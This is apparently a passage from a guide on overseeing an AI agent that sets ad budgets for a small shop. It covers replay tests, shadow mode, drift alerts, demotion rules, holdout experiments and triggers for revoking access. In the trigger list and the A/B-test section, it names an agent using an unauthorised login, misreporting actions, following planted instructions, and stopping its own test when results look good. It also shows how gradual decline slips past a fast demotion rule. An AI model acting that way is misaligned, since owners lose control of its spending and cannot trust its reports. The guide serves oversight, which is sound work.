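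In a small customer service test, the newest models tested broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. This is the closest result to the shop's mistake with cents. Models released since mid-2026 may do better, but these results give a shop little reason to skip the trial when it buys a more capable model.

An agent's own confidence cannot replace a trial either. Recent models' average confidence matches their success rate better than earlier models' did, but their confidence on individual answers has generally become better at separating right from wrong only in customer service, not on general tasks.

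### When old evidence stops counting

A clean record describes one version of an agent working under particular conditions. When those change, part of the record loses its value.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything the agent does | All saved cases, then a period without write access |
| Reworded instructions | Any decision that the instructions affect | All saved cases, with several versions of the wording |
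| New or changed tool | Actions that use the tool | Amounts, units and repeated requests |
| Changed API or database column | Everything read or written through it | Known values, checked against the source |
| New season or market | Choices of budget and audience | Data from the same season last year, with lower limits at first |

Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields, changed date formats and simulated faults, and most models coped well. Rewording the same instruction caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models. A shop that tests its agent after database changes but not after prompt edits may be neglecting the greater risk.

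Replaying past cases is the quickest way to rebuild the record. The audit trail already holds the data the agent saw for each decision. The shop can give the new version the same data and use software that records its write actions instead of sending them. The cases should include past mistakes, and the shop should run each case several times.

Suppose the old version handles 190 of 200 saved cases correctly and the new one handles 192. The new version may have fixed seven old failures but introduced five new ones. If one of the five is a wrong currency conversion, the shop shouldn't switch yet. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, automates this kind of comparison and demotes an agent when its results on replayed cases get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

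Saved cases cover only situations that have already occurred, and each starts from a prepared point. A live agent must also deal with the results of its own earlier actions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the related point that, in safety tests, a record of single attempts from prepared states does not directly measure the risk of a long series of attempts.

The next step is to run the new version on live data without write access while the old version keeps doing the work. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls this shadow mode, in which the agent proposes and a person decides. Staff can compare the two versions' proposals each morning. But if the old version sets a budget of $240 and the new one proposes $260, nobody finds out what the extra $20 would have earned.

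### Noticing a slow decline

An agent's performance can also drift without any announced change, as customers, prices and data shift. An anonymous attendee at the Digiday conference warned, without offering data, that a model will "reinterpret your intent over time". A shop can watch for drift by tracking how often reviewers reject requests, how large the agent's changes are, and how often the values sent differ from those it proposed.

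The most relevant test of demotion rules is a simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026). Its rule combines measures of trust, stability and risk into one score, which determines how much authority the agent has. The agent needs three good readings in a row to gain a level, but it loses authority at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings. The paper compares this rule with one that needs three readings to raise or lower authority.

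When performance fell suddenly, the faster rule left the agent with too much authority for an average of only 0.8 of the 20 intervals before recovery began, compared with about ten under the slower rule. When the same fall was spread over five to 20 intervals, the faster rule was almost never triggered, and the agent had too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 intervals, compared with about ten again under the slower rule. The simulation used invented signals and no real agent, but the weakness follows from the faster rule itself, because a decline in small enough steps never triggers it.

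Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of the score, though they haven't tested it. The shop can similarly set one alert for a bad night and another for a bad month. If reviewers normally reject two requests a month, six or more rejections would happen by chance in fewer than two months out of 100, so that many is a good reason to investigate even if no single night looked alarming. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network operations, also treats repeated human overrides as a reason to review an agent's level.

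### Obeying the rules and making good decisions

Audit trails, approval gates and error counts mostly show whether an agent followed the rules, but an agent can respect every limit and still waste money. Many companies do not measure well whether its budgets earned more than they cost. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports that, among 29 people whom IAB Europe asked how they evaluate AI tools, 69 per cent chose efficiency, 48 per cent chose lower media prices and only 21 per cent chose better audiences or targeting. Five had no formal measurement.

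The sales figures on an advertising platform can overstate an agent's performance. Platforms typically credit an advertisement with a sale if the customer saw or clicked it shortly before buying, but some of those customers would have bought anyway. An agent told to "spend more on what is selling" may therefore spend more on advertising to loyal customers who don't need persuading, which improves its reported results but gains the shop little.

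A holdout experiment measures the effect of advertising. For example, the shop could randomly divide 20,000 past customers into two equal groups, show the campaign to only one, and count the orders from both in its own database.

| | Customers | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Could see the campaign | 10,000 | 500 |
| Excluded from the campaign | 10,000 | 400 |
| Difference | | 100 |

The platform credits the campaign with 300 orders. At $32 profit each, they would bring in $9,600, or $5,600 after the $4,000 advertising bill. But the experiment suggests that the campaign caused only 100 orders, worth $3,200, so the shop lost $800.

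Chance could account for part of the difference. The 95 per cent range is about 43 to 157 extra orders, and the campaign needed 125 to break even. The shop can therefore reject the platform's figure of 300, but it can't be sure the campaign lost money. A larger or longer test would narrow the range.

This experiment tests the campaign, so the shop needs another comparison to test the agent. It could randomly choose half of its sales regions, let the agent set budgets there, and use a simple fixed rule in the other half, with the same total budget for each. If the agent's regions produced 1,050 orders and the others 1,000, chance could easily explain the gap. A small shop may need months to learn whether its agent makes better decisions than a fixed rule. If it can't tell, it has little reason to give the agent more freedom over budgets, however few mistakes the agent makes.

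Levitan and Patel note that Meta's MCP server can also create A/B tests and studies of this kind. A person should choose the groups, the measure and the end date, because an agent that controls its own test could stop it when the results look good or change the campaign halfway through.

### What should cut permissions at once

Some events justify removing write access before anyone knows the cause:

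- The platform shows a change under the agent's login that the audit trail lacks.
- The agent uses a login or token that nobody gave it for the task.
- The value it sends differs from the value it proposed.
- It reports an action that it didn't carry out.
- It follows instructions planted in a document or message.
- The audit trail stops recording.

Each of these should be enough by itself. If the shop combined them into one trust score, months of good reports could outweigh an unauthorised login. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested this with constructed failures in coding work. At the example settings, a rule based on a single score admitted 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked. But when another company's model wrote new cases without seeing the system, separate gates admitted 35 of 79 failures, and so did a better-tuned score. Neither method can react to a problem the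 system can't detect.

When something goes wrong, the shop should withdraw the agent's access to every task the problem could affect. A faulty currency conversion could affect budgets, bids and refunds, but probably not a report on the number of orders. An unexplained login could affect everything. If the cause is unclear, the shop should withdraw more access at first and restore it as it rules out explanations.

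Permissions can also end without an incident. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats access as lasting only while the agent meets the required measures of trust. A shop could make write access lapse every month unless a named person checks the agent's record and renews the access. The owner would then have to deliberately renew that trust, which may keep them from gradually paying less attention after many nights without problems.

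### Rebuilding trust after an incident

A run of nights without errors is poor evidence that a fault has gone if nobody knows what caused it. According to Lee and See, trust is less fragile when it has several foundations, such as a good record and an understanding of how the automation works, than when it has only one. The shop should therefore find the cause, fix it and test the fix before it starts counting clean actions again.

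The kind of repair determines how much evidence the shop needs. If the owner rewords the instructions to explain cents more clearly, the model still does the conversion and may still get it wrong. The shop would need about 300 test conversions to support an error rate below 1 per cent, and could run them in a test environment in an afternoon. If the agent instead states the budget in dollars and ordinary code converts it, the same input always gives the same result. A few well-chosen tests, including $240, an amount with cents and a budget just above the maximum, would then give good evidence that the conversion works.

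The error that wrongly marked 200 customers needs a different fix. Nobody had told the agent to subtract returned goods, so the owner has to define "high-value customer" and check the agent's next few lists against that definition. The agent can keep writing reports, but its budgets and customer lists should go back to the drafting stage.

The shop should not promote the agent again just because its results have recovered. In the simulation by Shihab and colleagues, the faster rule restored some authority after about 11 intervals, compared with 17 under the slower one. But 55 per cent of its promotions during recovery came while the trust measure was still below the researchers' threshold, compared with 48 per cent under the slower rule. The shop can avoid promoting the agent too early by requiring a minimum number of checked actions at each stage and a person's signature for each promotion.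 It should also add the $24,000 request to its saved cases, so that every later version of the agent must pass that test before changing a budget.
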